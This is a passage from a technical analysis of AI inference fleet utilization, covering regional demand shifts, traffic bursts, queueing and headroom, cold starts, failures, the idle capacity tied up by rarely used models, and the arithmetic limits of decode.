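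Customers in different time zones have a similar effect. Suppose two equally large groups of customers each follow the smooth wave from the marketplace example, eight hours apart. The swing in their combined demand is half as large, and a shared fleet sized for it runs at 82% average utilization instead of 69%. With three equal groups eight hours apart, the swings cancel. Real customer bases are less balanced. If there are two groups and one has 80% of the demand, average utilization is 76%.

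Demand swings less over the day in Zhu's simulated fleet, which serves three models. Zhu shifts the demand for one of them by eight hours to represent a second region. Interactive work then needs between 33% and 68% of the fleet over the day, a peak-to-trough ratio of about 2.1, compared with 2.6 for the marketplace, even though Zhu gives the largest model a stronger daily swing than the marketplace has.

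### Limits on moving load between regions

A provider gets the full benefit of time zone differences only if idle accelerators in one region can serve customers in another. Requests are easy to send between regions, since even 70,000 tokens of text take up only a few hundred kilobytes, but other constraints keep them in their home region.

Some customers need their data to stay in a particular country or region because of the law or their own rules. Zhu notes that Anthropic's price list includes a multiplier for data residency, which suggests that enough customers want this to justify a separate price. The provider can't send these customers' requests to an idle fleet on another continent, so it needs enough local capacity to meet their peak demand.

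Cached context makes work harder to move between regions, even where the law allows it. When a request at Ant Group continued an earlier one on the same replica after a short pause, the cache supplied 93% of its input tokens. Another region would have to process those tokens again or fetch the cache over a long-distance link. Moving a session therefore takes the least work at its start, before it has built up any context. The median session at Ant Group has only two requests, so there are many chances to do this. But the largest 5% of sessions produce 56% of requests, and much of that load stays where the session began. Long pauses offer another chance to move a session, because less of its context tends to be in the cache when the user returns.

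Agent sessions keep more than a cache between steps. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that sessions in commercial use often wait minutes or hours between steps while keeping their files, tools and conversation ready. In separate tests, a single session's working environment took up as much as 28 gigabytes of memory. A provider could move only the model's part of the work and leave the environment in place, but each step would then require long-distance communication. Chang and colleagues cut delays by up to 4.5 times by placing parts that communicate heavily close together, so separating them could slow some applications considerably.

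The other region also needs free capacity at the right time, with the right model loaded. Gao and colleagues measured model transfers of up to 145 seconds between clusters, which hardly matters for a shift that the provider can plan hours ahead. Local peaks are a bigger problem. When it is 10 a.m. in New York, it is 4 p.m. in Frankfurt, and a European fleet may still be close to its afternoon peak. East Asia is well into the night by then, but it is much farther away.

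Studies of routing can overstate how much load can move between regions. *Beyond Energy* (2026) uses the Azure data to model a day of requests across several regions and treats similar requests as interchangeable, so any share of them can go to any region. That assumption is reasonable for short, independent questions but much less reasonable for long agent sessions. In the two-region example, average utilization would be 69% if no request could move and 82% if every request could, and a real pair of fleets would fall in between.

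## Why do operators hold more capacity than the daily peak needs?

Operators keep spare capacity above the expected daily peak, partly because that peak is an hourly average and demand exceeds it during many seconds of the hour. A fleet sized only for the average would fall behind in those seconds. It would also have no reserve if demand exceeded the forecast or a replica crashed, and the operator couldn't add replicas quickly because a large model takes minutes to start. A very large pool may need only a few percent of spare capacity, while a service with two replicas may need to keep half its capacity spare.

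### Bursts within seconds

Fleet sizing usually starts with a Poisson process, in which requests arrive independently at a constant average rate. Even this model produces uneven traffic. A service that averages 20 requests a second would typically, by chance, get about 34 in the busiest second of a five-minute period.

Real traffic is often more uneven than a Poisson process. A common measure of unevenness is the coefficient of variation of the gaps between requests (their standard deviation divided by their mean), which is 1 for a Poisson process. Xiang and colleagues found values above 1 in a 20-minute sample from Alibaba's general-purpose models.

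Gao and colleagues examined three five-minute windows of Microsoft's Azure data second by second. Load in the busiest second of each window was 4.22, 1.73 and 1.58 times that window's average. Chance alone would produce the two lower ratios at around 20 requests a second, but it would produce the 4.22 only if the service was receiving one or two requests a second.

Because requests can queue briefly, an operator can get through such a second with capacity for less than 4.22 times the average load. If the fleet can handle twice the average load, the last request to arrive in that second waits about 1.1 seconds, which may still meet a 2-second target for the first token. With capacity for only 1.2 times the average load, the wait would be about 2.5 seconds. An operator with a stricter latency target therefore needs more spare capacity for bursts.

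Xiang and colleagues tested how much realistic traffic matters when estimating the size of a fleet. They took ten minutes of real traffic, 30,000 requests in all, and looked for the number of replicas that would keep the 99th-percentile time to first token within 2.25 seconds and the gap between tokens within half a second. The real traffic needed 24 replicas. They estimated 12 using the usual kind of artificial traffic, which has one arrival pattern for all customers and randomly drawn request lengths, and 25 using artificial traffic built up customer by customer. Real traffic differs from the usual artificial traffic in more than timing. A burst often comes from one large customer whose requests resemble each other, so if that customer sends long prompts, the workload grows faster than the number of requests.

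### How waiting grows with load

Bursts do more damage on a busy machine. Take a single server that handles one request at a time, with Poisson arrivals and service times that vary randomly (following an exponential distribution). If the server is busy for a share *u* of the time, an arriving request finds *u* ÷ (1 − *u*) others ahead of it on average, and each of them takes one average service time to clear. Therefore

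mean wait, in service times = *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

The wait is 1 service time at 50% load, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%. Raising the load from 80% to 95% gets 19% more work out of the server but makes customers wait nearly five times as long.

For more irregular traffic, a standard approximation multiplies this wait by the average of two squared coefficients of variation, one for the gaps between requests and one for the service times. If the coefficient is 2 for the gaps and 1 for the service times, the wait is 2.5 times as long. A server with such traffic reaches a mean wait of 4 service times at 62% load instead of 80%.

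In a pool of many replicas, a request waits only if all of them are busy. Let *R* be the average number of replicas that the traffic would occupy if there were always enough. With Poisson arrivals, the number needed at any moment varies around *R* with a standard deviation of about √*R*. This leads to the square-root staffing rule, which call centers also use:

capacity = *R* + *β*√*R*

The operator chooses *β* based on how rarely customers should have to wait. In a large pool with *β* = 2, roughly 3% of requests wait.

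| Load *R* (replicas) | Spare replicas at *β* = 2 | Spare as share of load | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 100% | 50% |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 98% |

The saving applies only to replicas that can take any request in the pool. If the load of 10,000 is split across 100 models with a load of 100 each, every model needs its own 20 spare replicas, and the total is 2,000 instead of 200. A provider that serves many models in many regions has many smaller pools, even if its fleet is large.

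*inference-fleet-sim* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same economies of scale with a planning tool that simulates fleets. When traffic grew 16-fold, from 25 to 400 requests a second, the number of GPUs needed to meet the latency target grew only from 4 to 23. Most of the saving came at lower traffic, since doubling traffic from 200 to 400 requests a second nearly doubled the number of GPUs needed, from 12 to 23.

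The rule works less well when demand is correlated, as when a news event or an outage at a competitor raises everyone's demand at once. If demand rises by 10%, a load that needed 10,000 replicas needs 1,000 more, five times the 200 spare replicas the rule provides.

Batching changes the picture in another way. The rule treats a replica as either free or busy, while a real one works on dozens of requests together. As load rises, the batch grows and all the answers slow down, well before anyone has to queue. Chen and colleagues model the time for one decode step with *n* requests in the batch as

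step time = *W* + *H* × *n*

For the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3 on H100s, they set *W* to 4 milliseconds and *H* to 0.32. Output then can't exceed one token per 0.32 milliseconds, or about 3,100 tokens a second. If customers demand a share *u* of that maximum, the batch grows until output matches demand. Leaving prefill aside, the algebra gives

time per token = *W* ÷ (1 − *u*)

The time per token rises as steeply as in the queueing formula. A token takes 8 milliseconds at 50% of maximum output, 20 at 80% and 80 at 95%. A limit of 15 milliseconds per token, as in MLPerf's interactive test, would hold this replica to 73% of its maximum output, while the server test's limit of 80 milliseconds would allow 95%. Under the stricter limit, the operator can't use the remaining 27% for interactive traffic without missing the target, so it isn't a reserve for that traffic. Queues form later,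 when the KV cache has no room for another request.

Very long requests can make a fleet miss its latency target even at low load. Chen and colleagues simulated 24 H100s serving agents, with some requests lasting up to 300 seconds. At about 30% utilization, the 99th-percentile time to first token was 1,052 milliseconds, just over the target of 1,000. Adding one GPU and splitting the fleet into separate pools for short and long requests cut it to 17 and 147 milliseconds, respectively. The traffic was synthetic and the miss was narrow, but the example shows that better routing can sometimes replace a good deal of spare capacity.

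### Cold starts

An operator could hold less headroom if new replicas were ready within seconds. Small models come close. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) reports that vLLM took 20 seconds to start with a three-billion-parameter model on an H100. During startup, vLLM launches its processes, loads the tokenizer (which turns text into tokens), builds the model and reads in the weights. It also compiles code for the GPU, measures how much memory is left for the KV cache, and records sequences of GPU operations, called CUDA graphs, to speed up later steps. Most of this work runs on the CPU, so the GPU is assigned but largely idle.

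The time to load weights grows in proportion to the model's size. Kabakibo and colleagues measured about a second or less for the smallest models and nearly five seconds for one with 16 billion parameters. The test conditions were favorable because the weights were already in the server's main memory, and the measurements exclude the time to start a container or fetch files over a network.

Larger models take minutes to start. *InstantInfer* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model took 107 seconds to start in vLLM: 26 seconds to start the processes, 58 to set up the model, and 23 for the final stage, which includes preparing the KV cache and CUDA graphs. In SGLang, another widely used serving program, startup took 141 seconds, including 56 for the final stage.

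Faster storage and networks shorten only part of a model's startup time. *Foundry* (2026) cites a technique that loads a trillion-parameter model in under two seconds, which leaves recording CUDA graphs as the main delay. In *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo*, Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues (2026) restarted four models on eight NVIDIA B200 chips. The restarts took between 80 and 157 seconds, even with the weights in main memory and the compiled code saved from earlier.

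These figures apply when the operator already has a suitable machine with the model's files close by. *Serving Models, Fast and Slow* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that putting a model on new machines in Microsoft's cloud takes about 10 minutes if the weights are in the same region, and about two hours if they have to come from another one.

Operators need more headroom when replicas take longer to start, because demand can keep growing in the meantime. If morning demand grows each hour by 30% of current capacity, a 10-minute start requires 5% headroom and a two-hour start requires 60%. Operators can avoid most of this headroom by starting replicas before the rise, provided the forecast is right.

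### Forecast errors

Jaiswal and colleagues give the example of a replica that can process 4,000 tokens a second and takes five minutes to start. If the operator waits until load reaches 4,000 to start another replica, customers get slow service for five minutes, but if the threshold is 3,500, a short burst can trigger the start of a replica that isn't needed.

Their system therefore forecasts the load for each model and region every hour. It plans for the highest rate in the coming hour and adds a buffer of 10% of the deferrable work that arrived in the past hour. To correct for bad forecasts, in the last 20 minutes of the hour it keeps adding replicas beyond the planned number if the load is at least five times the forecast, and keeps removing them if the load is half the forecast or less. They expect forecast errors whenever bursts are frequent.

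Demand for a new model is especially hard to forecast because nobody has used it yet. Suppose customers of an old model occupy 100 replicas, and the provider expects between 40% and 70% of them to switch to its successor in the first week. Until the provider knows the real share, it needs 70 replicas of the new model and 60 of the old one, or 130 replicas for a load of 100, even if the launch attracts no new customers and both models need the same hardware.

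Demand can also grow faster over weeks and months than operators planned for. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of production incidents, recommends that providers forecast token growth and automate decisions to add capacity. Otherwise engineers have to add it by hand during an incident, which prolongs the disruption.

### Failures

Saereesitthipitak and colleagues provide unusually detailed data on serving failures. Over 18 weeks, an NVIDIA cluster of 918 GPUs and about 150 replicas had 5,762 restarts, or 46 a day. The average replica restarted about every three days, and the median recovery took 3.5 minutes. Recoveries took 2,967 GPU-hours in total, about 0.1% of the cluster's GPU-hours, so on average they kept about one GPU out of service.

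Broken chips caused few of these restarts. In 4,443 cases, the replica restarted on the same GPUs with no sign of a serious hardware fault, and the cause of the other restarts is unclear. Only three incidents definitely required a GPU reset. Software is a common cause of failures elsewhere too. *GhostServe* (2026) cites a Microsoft study of 156 severe incidents in which around 60% of failures occurred in the inference engine, the program that runs the model.

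Hardware failures are less frequent but last longer. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many cases needing repair by the vendor. If each repair took a week, between 0.5% and 1.2% of the hardware would be out of service at any time. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) cites an average uptime of 99.5% per server. At that rate, a model spread over 40 servers would be unavailable about 18% of the time if it stopped whenever any server failed.

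Customers notice the loss of a replica when the others can't take over its work, an effect that averages like 0.1% don't show. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues gave two replicas a load they could handle together but one could not handle alone, then shut one down. During the 148 seconds it took to return, the median time to first token rose from 1.3 seconds to about 20. The surviving replica's KV cache had room for only 55 requests and was full after about 110 seconds.

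A service that must survive the loss of one replica out of *N* at the peak can't load its replicas beyond (*N* − 1) ÷ *N* of their capacity. The limit is 50% for two replicas, 75% for four and 99% for a hundred, so small services must keep a far larger share of their capacity spare than large ones. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues report that operators routinely hold such spare capacity, and their 0.1% figure excludes it.

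A large pool loses its advantage when many replicas fail together, as they might after a power or network fault. *LUMEN* (Cao, Han and colleagues, 2026) simulated a cluster that lost one of its four replicas, and the mean time to first token rose from 1.16 to 4.69 seconds. Of the affected requests, 97.3% were on replicas that had not failed. In simulations of larger clusters, with up to 64 replicas, losing a quarter of the replicas caused about the same delay at every size.

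A much higher estimate of the losses from failures appeared in October 2026. In *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*, an article for the technology site TechRadar, Cawley (2026) reported NVIDIA's estimate that failures and restarts account for 10% of the power. NVIDIA gives the same figure in *Maximizing AI Factory Performance per Watt*, a post about its power-management software. In the post's example, a 100-megawatt site loses 20 megawatts to facility overhead, 10 in the racks, and 10 to inefficiency during failures, restarts and checkpointing, which leaves 60 for AI work.

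NVIDIA's example is a poor guide to serving. Checkpointing usually means saving a model's progress during training, where a single failure can halt thousands of chips and destroy the work done since the last save. NVIDIA calls the example representative but gives no measurements to support it, and the post promotes a product meant to recover lost power. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* explains the same 60% figure differently, attributing it to cooling and inefficiencies in the racks without mentioning failures. In the first post's example, failures and checkpointing take 10 of the 70 megawatts left after overhead and rack losses, or 14%. That is more than a hundred times the share of GPU-hours that recoveries took in NVIDIA's own serving cluster.

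### Weighing shortages against idle machines

An operator can always make shortages rarer by buying more accelerators, so at some point it has to decide that the next one isn't worth the money. Economists know this as the newsvendor problem, after a vendor who has to buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Let *c*ₛ be the cost of being one accelerator short for an hour, including lost sales and annoyed customers, and *c*ᵢ the cost of one idle accelerator-hour. Another accelerator pays for itself as long as

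chance that demand needs it × *c*ₛ > chance that it stays idle × *c*ᵢ

The best capacity is therefore the level that covers peak demand with probability *c*ₛ ÷ (*c*ₛ + *c*ᵢ). Suppose peak demand is normally distributed, with a mean of 1,000 accelerators and a standard deviation of 100. If a shortage costs four times as much as an idle machine, the operator should cover peak demand 80% of the time, which takes 1,084 accelerators. If a shortage costs 19 times as much, the target rises to 95% and the fleet needs about 1,164. At 99 times as much, the target is 99% and the fleet needs 1,233.

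Shortages are probably expensive for AI providers, since a customer who gets errors or long waits may move to a competitor. Jaiswal and colleagues write that most cloud providers put user experience first and typically buy more GPU capacity than they need. A provider that can't get enough chips may have to hold less spare capacity than the formula gives.

A provider with a good use for idle accelerators should hold more spare capacity, as long as it can take the machines back in time. If deferrable work recovers half the cost of an idle hour, a shortage goes from costing four times as much as idleness to eight times as much, and the best fleet in the example grows from 1,084 accelerators to 1,122. A large reserve is therefore not necessarily a sign of poor planning.

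The settings in Chen and colleagues' planning tool give a rough idea of the total spare capacity needed. The tool limits planned utilization to 85% to keep queues short, and one of its options adds 5% for failed machines. Together, these settings make a fleet about 24% larger than its peak load requires. For Azure's conversation service, where the peak is 1.7 times the weekly average, they would lower average utilization from 59% of capacity to about 47%. A provider with very large pools and fast restarts could manage with less spare capacity, while one that offers many models in separate regions might need more.

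## How much capacity is tied up by rarely used models?

Small services need the most spare capacity relative to their size, and rarely used models are the extreme case. To avoid cold starts, a provider must keep at least one replica of each model loaded, even if it gets only a few requests an hour. A provider that offers many such models can end up with thousands of accelerators sitting mostly idle.

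Alibaba's Model Studio, a cloud service that offers thousands of models, is the best-documented case. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of 779 models studied, 94.1% received only 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs. That is about 5,300 GPUs for 733 models, or about seven each.

The sample more likely covers a day of traffic than the one hour stated in the slides that Xiang and colleagues presented with the paper. Over a day, the rarely used models would have averaged 0.036 requests a second each, close to the typical rate of 0.037 given in the paper. Over an hour, they would have averaged 0.86. If the sample covers a day, each of the 5,300 GPUs averaged about one request every three and a half minutes, while a GPU that serves a single popular model can handle several requests a second.

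Other platforms have similar catalogs. *C2CServe* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that in a three-week trace of 89 Alibaba models, the median active model had no requests in 96% of hours. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) counted 9,174 models over a year on one platform (Chutes, judging by the name of the published data). At most, a little over 400 of them received requests on any one day, though some of the others may have existed only briefly. At Ant Group, about 3,000 of the 4,000 cards that Shi and colleagues classed as serving rarely used models had no customer traffic at all.

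### How many models are active at once?

The obvious remedy is to let models take turns on a GPU. How much this saves depends on how many models have a request in progress at the same moment, and Xiang and colleagues derive a formula for that number. Suppose each of *M* models receives λ requests a second, arriving as a Poisson process, and each request takes *T* seconds. A model is active if at least one request arrived in the last *T* seconds. The average number of arrivals in that time is λ*T*, so the chance of no arrivals is e^(−λ*T*). Therefore

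average number of active models = *M* × (1 − e^(−λ*T*))

For Alibaba's rarely used models, λ is 0.037 and *T* is 16.79 seconds, so λ*T* is about 0.62. Out of 100 such models, about 47 are active at any moment. The 100 models together receive only 3.7 requests a second, which a few GPUs could handle if all the requests were for the same model. But requests for different models can't share a batch. If the provider switches models only between requests, it needs one GPU per active model, assuming each model fits on one GPU. The number of active models also varies, with a standard deviation of about five, so the provider would want closer to 57 GPUs than 47. With fewer, some requests would have to wait for another customer's 17-second answer to finish.

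Switching between requests therefore saves a little under half of the 100 GPUs, even though a handful could handle the work. The saving shrinks as requests take longer. About 7 of the 100 models would be active at once with 2-second requests, compared with 89 with 60-second requests.

Real traffic comes in clusters, and when a model's requests overlap, the model is active for less of the day than the formula predicts. *Prism* (Yu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) examines four traces from two inference providers and a site where people compare chatbots. On average, between 23% and 50% of the models were active at once, so Alibaba's 47% is near the top of the range.

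### Switching in the middle of an answer

Xiang and colleagues built Aegaeon, a system that can pause one model partway through its answers, run another model, and then resume the first. Customers may not notice the pause, because a GPU often generates text faster than the provider has promised to deliver it.

In one of their examples, the target is one token every 100 milliseconds, but each decode step takes only 25. In 3 seconds, the GPU generates 120 tokens for every answer in the batch, enough for 12 seconds of output at the target speed. That leaves 9 seconds for other models and for switching between them. Three models can take turns of 3 seconds each, with 3 seconds in total for switching, and all of their customers still receive a token every 100 milliseconds.

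This trick can't hide a delay before the first token, since there is no earlier output to draw on. Aegaeon therefore runs prefill on separate GPUs. It processes requests roughly in order of arrival, but groups up to eight requests for the same model to avoid extra switches between models.

Switching also has to be fast. Restarting vLLM with a 13-billion-parameter model took up to 26.9 seconds, most of it for setting up the software. Aegaeon leaves the software running and replaces only the weights and the KV cache. It keeps weights in the server's main memory, which has room for dozens of models, and often loads the next model while the current one is still working. In tests, about half of the switches were almost instant, and the rest took less than a second.

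On a test cluster of 16 GPUs, Aegaeon served up to 70 models of 6 to 14 billion parameters, each receiving one request every ten seconds on average. Xiang and colleagues report this as seven models per GPU, counting only the ten GPUs that ran decode, but the figure is 4.4 across all 16. The latency target was also loose, requiring 90% of tokens to arrive on time with limits of 10 seconds for the first token and 100 milliseconds for each later one. With limits of 3 seconds and 30 milliseconds, Aegaeon could serve only about 12.5% more models than the best alternative. At 2 seconds and 20 milliseconds, it no longer beat MuxServe, a system that keeps two models on the same GPU.

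### What Alibaba saved

Alibaba then used Aegaeon to serve 47 of Model Studio's models, with up to 72 billion parameters. This cut the number of GPUs used for them by 82%, from 1,192 to 213. Average GPU utilization had been 13.3% on a replica of the least busy model and 33.9% on one of the busiest. With Aegaeon, it was 48.1% over 70 hours, during which Xiang and colleagues saw no missed latency targets.

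Switching may not account for all of the 82% saving in GPUs. Of the 47 models, 28 need one GPU per replica and 19 need four, so a single replica of each would take 104 GPUs. The old arrangement had more than eleven times that many. Two dedicated replicas of each model would take 208 GPUs, slightly fewer than Aegaeon uses. That might not have been enough for the busiest models, but Alibaba could probably have saved many GPUs just by running fewer replicas. Sharing does make such cuts safer, because the models can draw on a common reserve for bursts and failures. Xiang and colleagues do not compare Aegaeon with a dedicated fleet that has fewer replicas, so it is hard to tell how much of the saving depended on switching.

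The number of GPUs fell by a factor of 5.6, while utilization rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 3.6. If utilization is NVIDIA's standard measure, batching could explain why it rose by less than the GPU count fell. Requests that used to run alone on separate replicas of the same model can now share a batch, so the GPUs are busy for less total time while producing the same answers.

The 979 GPUs saved are about 3% of the 30,000 in the sample. If all 733 rarely used models needed 4.5 GPUs each, as in Aegaeon's deployment, they would take up about 3,300 GPUs instead of 5,300, freeing 2,000, or 7% of the fleet. Applying the 82% cut to all 5,300 GPUs would free about 14.5% of the fleet, but that is probably too optimistic because the 47 models in the deployment started with 25 GPUs each, compared with about seven for the typical rarely used model.

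### Sharing memory between models

Having two models take turns on a GPU works poorly when both keep receiving requests, since the GPU may spend more time loading weights than processing requests. Keeping both models loaded avoids this but ties up memory. At Novita AI, one of the providers that Yu and colleagues studied, models were idle more than 70% of the time, and giving each model a fixed share of memory would have left half of the GPU memory occupied but unused.

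The serving system Prism keeps several models on a GPU and moves memory between them as demand changes. Each serving program receives a large range of memory addresses for its KV cache, with no physical memory attached in advance. When a request needs cache space, Prism attaches physical memory in 2-megabyte pieces, which it can give to another model once the request is done. The serving program runs as if it had a GPU to itself. If a model stays idle while other models need GPU memory, Prism moves the idle model's weights to main memory. Moving them back takes about 0.7 seconds for models of up to 8 billion parameters and 1.5 seconds for a model of 70 billion.

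Prism also has to avoid putting several memory-hungry models on the same GPU. It ranks GPUs by a measure of pressure:

pressure = total of (tokens per second × cache per token ÷ target time per token) ÷ memory available for caches

The total covers all the models on the GPU. Prism places the most demanding models first, each on the GPU where the resulting pressure is lowest.

In the largest test, Prism served 58 models on 16 H100s and met 99% of its targets for time to first token, while the best rival needed 32 H100s. The targets were no more than about 0.65 seconds, much stricter than Aegaeon's. However, 43 of the 58 models had 3 billion parameters or fewer. Models that small fit together easily, so a provider of large models should expect a smaller gain. Yu and colleagues argue that Aegaeon handles rapidly changing demand badly, but they did not test the two systems against each other.

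Sharing slows responses when no memory is idle. With two steadily busy models on one GPU, Prism made the first token 4% slower and later tokens 13% slower.

Two companies tested Prism by copying their live requests to two identical clusters, only one of which used it. One company got 3.89 times as many tokens per GPU with Prism, and the other got 2.86 times as much revenue per GPU. It is unclear why the ratios are so large if both clusters received the same requests. The cluster without Prism may have failed to keep up, or the comparison may count only the GPUs in use, so the results are not evidence that either company could give up two-thirds of its GPUs. Still, companies already use Prism's memory-sharing software in clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, so some of the capacity that rarely used models once tied up is no longer idle.

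Luo and colleagues leave the weights in main memory even while a model is running, so a rarely used model takes up no GPU memory between requests. Cold starts were up to 7.1 times as fast as with earlier systems. The approach requires NVIDIA chips with an unusually fast link between the GPU and main memory.

### Capacity reserved for one customer or region

A popular model can also leave capacity idle if the provider divides its replicas into pools that can't share load. Microsoft sells "provisioned throughput", which it holds for a single customer and bills by the hour whether or not any requests arrive. Customers can't pause it, and if they give up part of it overnight, they may not be able to get it back in the morning. Microsoft also advises against adjusting it as traffic changes. A sensible customer therefore reserves enough for the busiest hour and keeps it all night. If that customer's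 demand followed the same pattern as Azure's coding service, it would use about 36% of what it paid for. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells similar reservations for one or three months at a time.

The provider gets paid for this idle capacity, so it has less reason to reduce it than to reduce the number of unsold GPUs. It could get paid twice for the same machines by renting them out, but only for work that it can interrupt as soon as the original customer returns.

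Serving a model separately in each region raises the minimum number of replicas it needs. A model that gets one request a minute needs one replica if a single site can serve everyone, but five if customers in five regions require local processing. Local processing ties up less extra capacity for busier models, since they need several replicas in each region anyway.

### Old model versions

Companies that sell only their own models have much shorter catalogs than Alibaba, but each new release leaves behind an older version that some customers want to keep. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) explains that the company doesn't keep every model available because the cost "scales roughly linearly with each model we serve". Anthropic retired Opus 3 in January 2026, but paid users of its chatbot can still choose it.

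OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That is still 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users, enough to keep many replicas busy. When a provider retires such a model, most of the load moves to its successor, so the provider saves mainly the spare capacity it held for the old model. In May, OpenAI announced that it would retire two more little-used models from ChatGPT so that it could "better serve" its newest ones. In both cases it left the models available to developers through its API, so it still had to keep some replicas running.

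Cloud companies also discourage continued use of old models. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, new customers can't use a model that is being phased out, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without a request. Those who keep using the model until it is retired should expect higher prices. With such policies, rarely used models probably tie up a much smaller share of the leading developers' fleets than the 17.7% at Alibaba, although none of these developers publishes a figure.

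### Separate pools for work that can wait

Shi and colleagues describe another common way providers divide their GPUs. Each interactive service has enough GPUs for its own peak, while deferrable work runs on separate machines that also have to cover a peak. A job can therefore wait in one queue while nearby GPUs are idle.

The loss can be large even if the deferrable pool is always busy. An interactive fleet of 1,000 accelerators that averages 69% of capacity, as in the marketplace example, has about 7,400 idle accelerator-hours a day. A separate pool of 300 accelerators that runs deferrable work around the clock uses 7,200. If all of that work could wait for quiet hours and run on the interactive fleet, the provider would need only 1,000 accelerators instead of 1,300. Real fleets need headroom and some jobs have deadlines, so the full saving is out of reach, but the possible saving is large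 enough that Microsoft has worked on merging its own interactive and batch pools.

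## How much of a busy accelerator goes unused?

So far, most of the idle capacity has come from accelerators with too few requests. Even an accelerator that generates answers without pause leaves most of its arithmetic capacity unused, because during decode it can calculate much faster than it can read from memory. It also loses time waiting for other accelerators, or for instructions from the host computer's CPU.

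### The arithmetic of decode

To generate one token for each request in a batch, a replica reads every weight of the model once. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per request. A 16-bit weight takes up 2 bytes, so with *B* requests in the batch

operations per byte = 2*B* ÷ 2 = *B*

An H100 can read 3,350 billion bytes a second, according to *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026). The same paper gives its 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second, but that rating applies only when half of the weights are zero in a regular pattern. For ordinary models the limit is half as high, about 989 trillion. The chip can therefore perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and

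share of peak arithmetic ≤ *B* ÷ 295

For an eight-billion-parameter model, reading the 16 gigabytes of weights takes 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for 32 requests takes about half a millisecond. A batch of 32 can therefore use at most about 11% of the chip's arithmetic capacity, and a single request about 0.3%.

Measurements on real chips are consistent with this. In the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights, Wang and colleagues recorded about 95 operations per byte during prefill and about 8 during decode. *RAPID-Serve* (2026) reports that decode ran at a similar speed on half of the GPU's compute units. Prefill leaves memory bandwidth unused instead. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) reports that prefill reaches peak bandwidth only briefly, while decode stays near the peak throughout.

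### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only the weights, but each decode step also reads the KV cache of every request. Requests usually have separate caches, so a larger batch doesn't reduce the cache reads per request. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, the cache takes about 0.13 megabytes per token. With 4,000 tokens each, 32 requests add nearly 17 gigabytes to the 16 gigabytes of weights. The step then takes twice as long, and the chip uses about 6% of its arithmetic capacity instead of 11%. Even with unlimited memory, a larger batch couldn't raise that share above 12%, because each added request brings another half a gigabyte to read.

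Mixture-of-experts models do even less arithmetic for each byte they read. They divide much of each layer into separate parts, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. The vLLM team notes that DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, sends each token to 8 of 128 experts, so in a batch of 32 tokens each expert gets two on average. If the choices were random, the batch would still need about 87% of the experts, so the chip would read most of the weights but perform only about two operations per byte. Providers can raise that number by spreading one set of experts over many accelerators and pooling the tokens from all their batches.

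Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the time needed to read them, so the replica produces more tokens whether the chip calculates in 16 bits or 8. With 16-bit calculation, a batch of 32 can then use up to 22% of the chip's arithmetic capacity, but 8-bit calculation doubles the chip's peak speed, which brings that maximum back to 11%.

Speculative decoding uses the spare arithmetic capacity. A small draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks the guesses in one pass. In LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro*, an August 2026 benchmark on NVIDIA's H20 chips, this raised the speed of a single request with a 256,000-token prompt from 38 to 174 tokens a second. Some of the extra arithmetic goes to guesses that the large model rejects, so higher arithmetic utilization doesn't mean an equal gain in output.

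The benchmark also suggests that peak arithmetic has little effect on the speed a single user gets. NVIDIA's newer B300 has about 45.6 times the H20's peak arithmetic at the precisions used, but only 1.67 times its memory speed. The best reported speed for one user was 383.7 tokens a second on the B300 and 271 on the H20, a ratio of 1.42. Software differences probably affect that ratio too.

### Speed against output

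Larger batches increase total output but slow the response to each user. LMSYS reports that a node of eight H20s running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, generated 271 tokens a second for one user. In a high-output setup with 128 users, the node generated 4,670 tokens a second, 17 times as many, but each user got only about 36.

The setups differ in more than batch size. The single-user test ran the whole model on one node with a 256,000-token prompt. The high-output figure comes from two nodes running together, with 16 requests per GPU and 4,000-token prompts. With 4,000-token prompts, the single-user node produced 213 tokens a second, so the gap in output is 22-fold.

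A fairer comparison changes only the number of requests. LMSYS did this on the two-node setup with 4,000-token prompts:

| Requests per GPU | Output per GPU (tokens/s) | Speed for each user (tokens/s) | Time per token (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 77 | 13 |
| 2 | 130 | 65 | 15 |
| 4 | 237 | 59 | 17 |
| 8 | 397 | 50 | 20 |
| 16 | 584 | 37 | 27 |
| 32 | 760 | 24 | 42 |

Going from 1 request per GPU to 32 raises output tenfold and cuts each user's speed by about two-thirds. With a latency target of 21 milliseconds per token, the provider could run about 8 requests per GPU and get roughly half the output it gets at 32. A limit of 15 milliseconds, as in MLPerf's interactive test of a different model, would allow only one request per GPU, so a GPU could be fully committed to customers while producing a tenth of the output it would at 32.

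Long prompts lower the maximum output. With 256,000-token prompts, each GPU in the same setup had room for only 8 requests and produced at most 341 tokens a second.

### How many slow tokens does a fast one cost?

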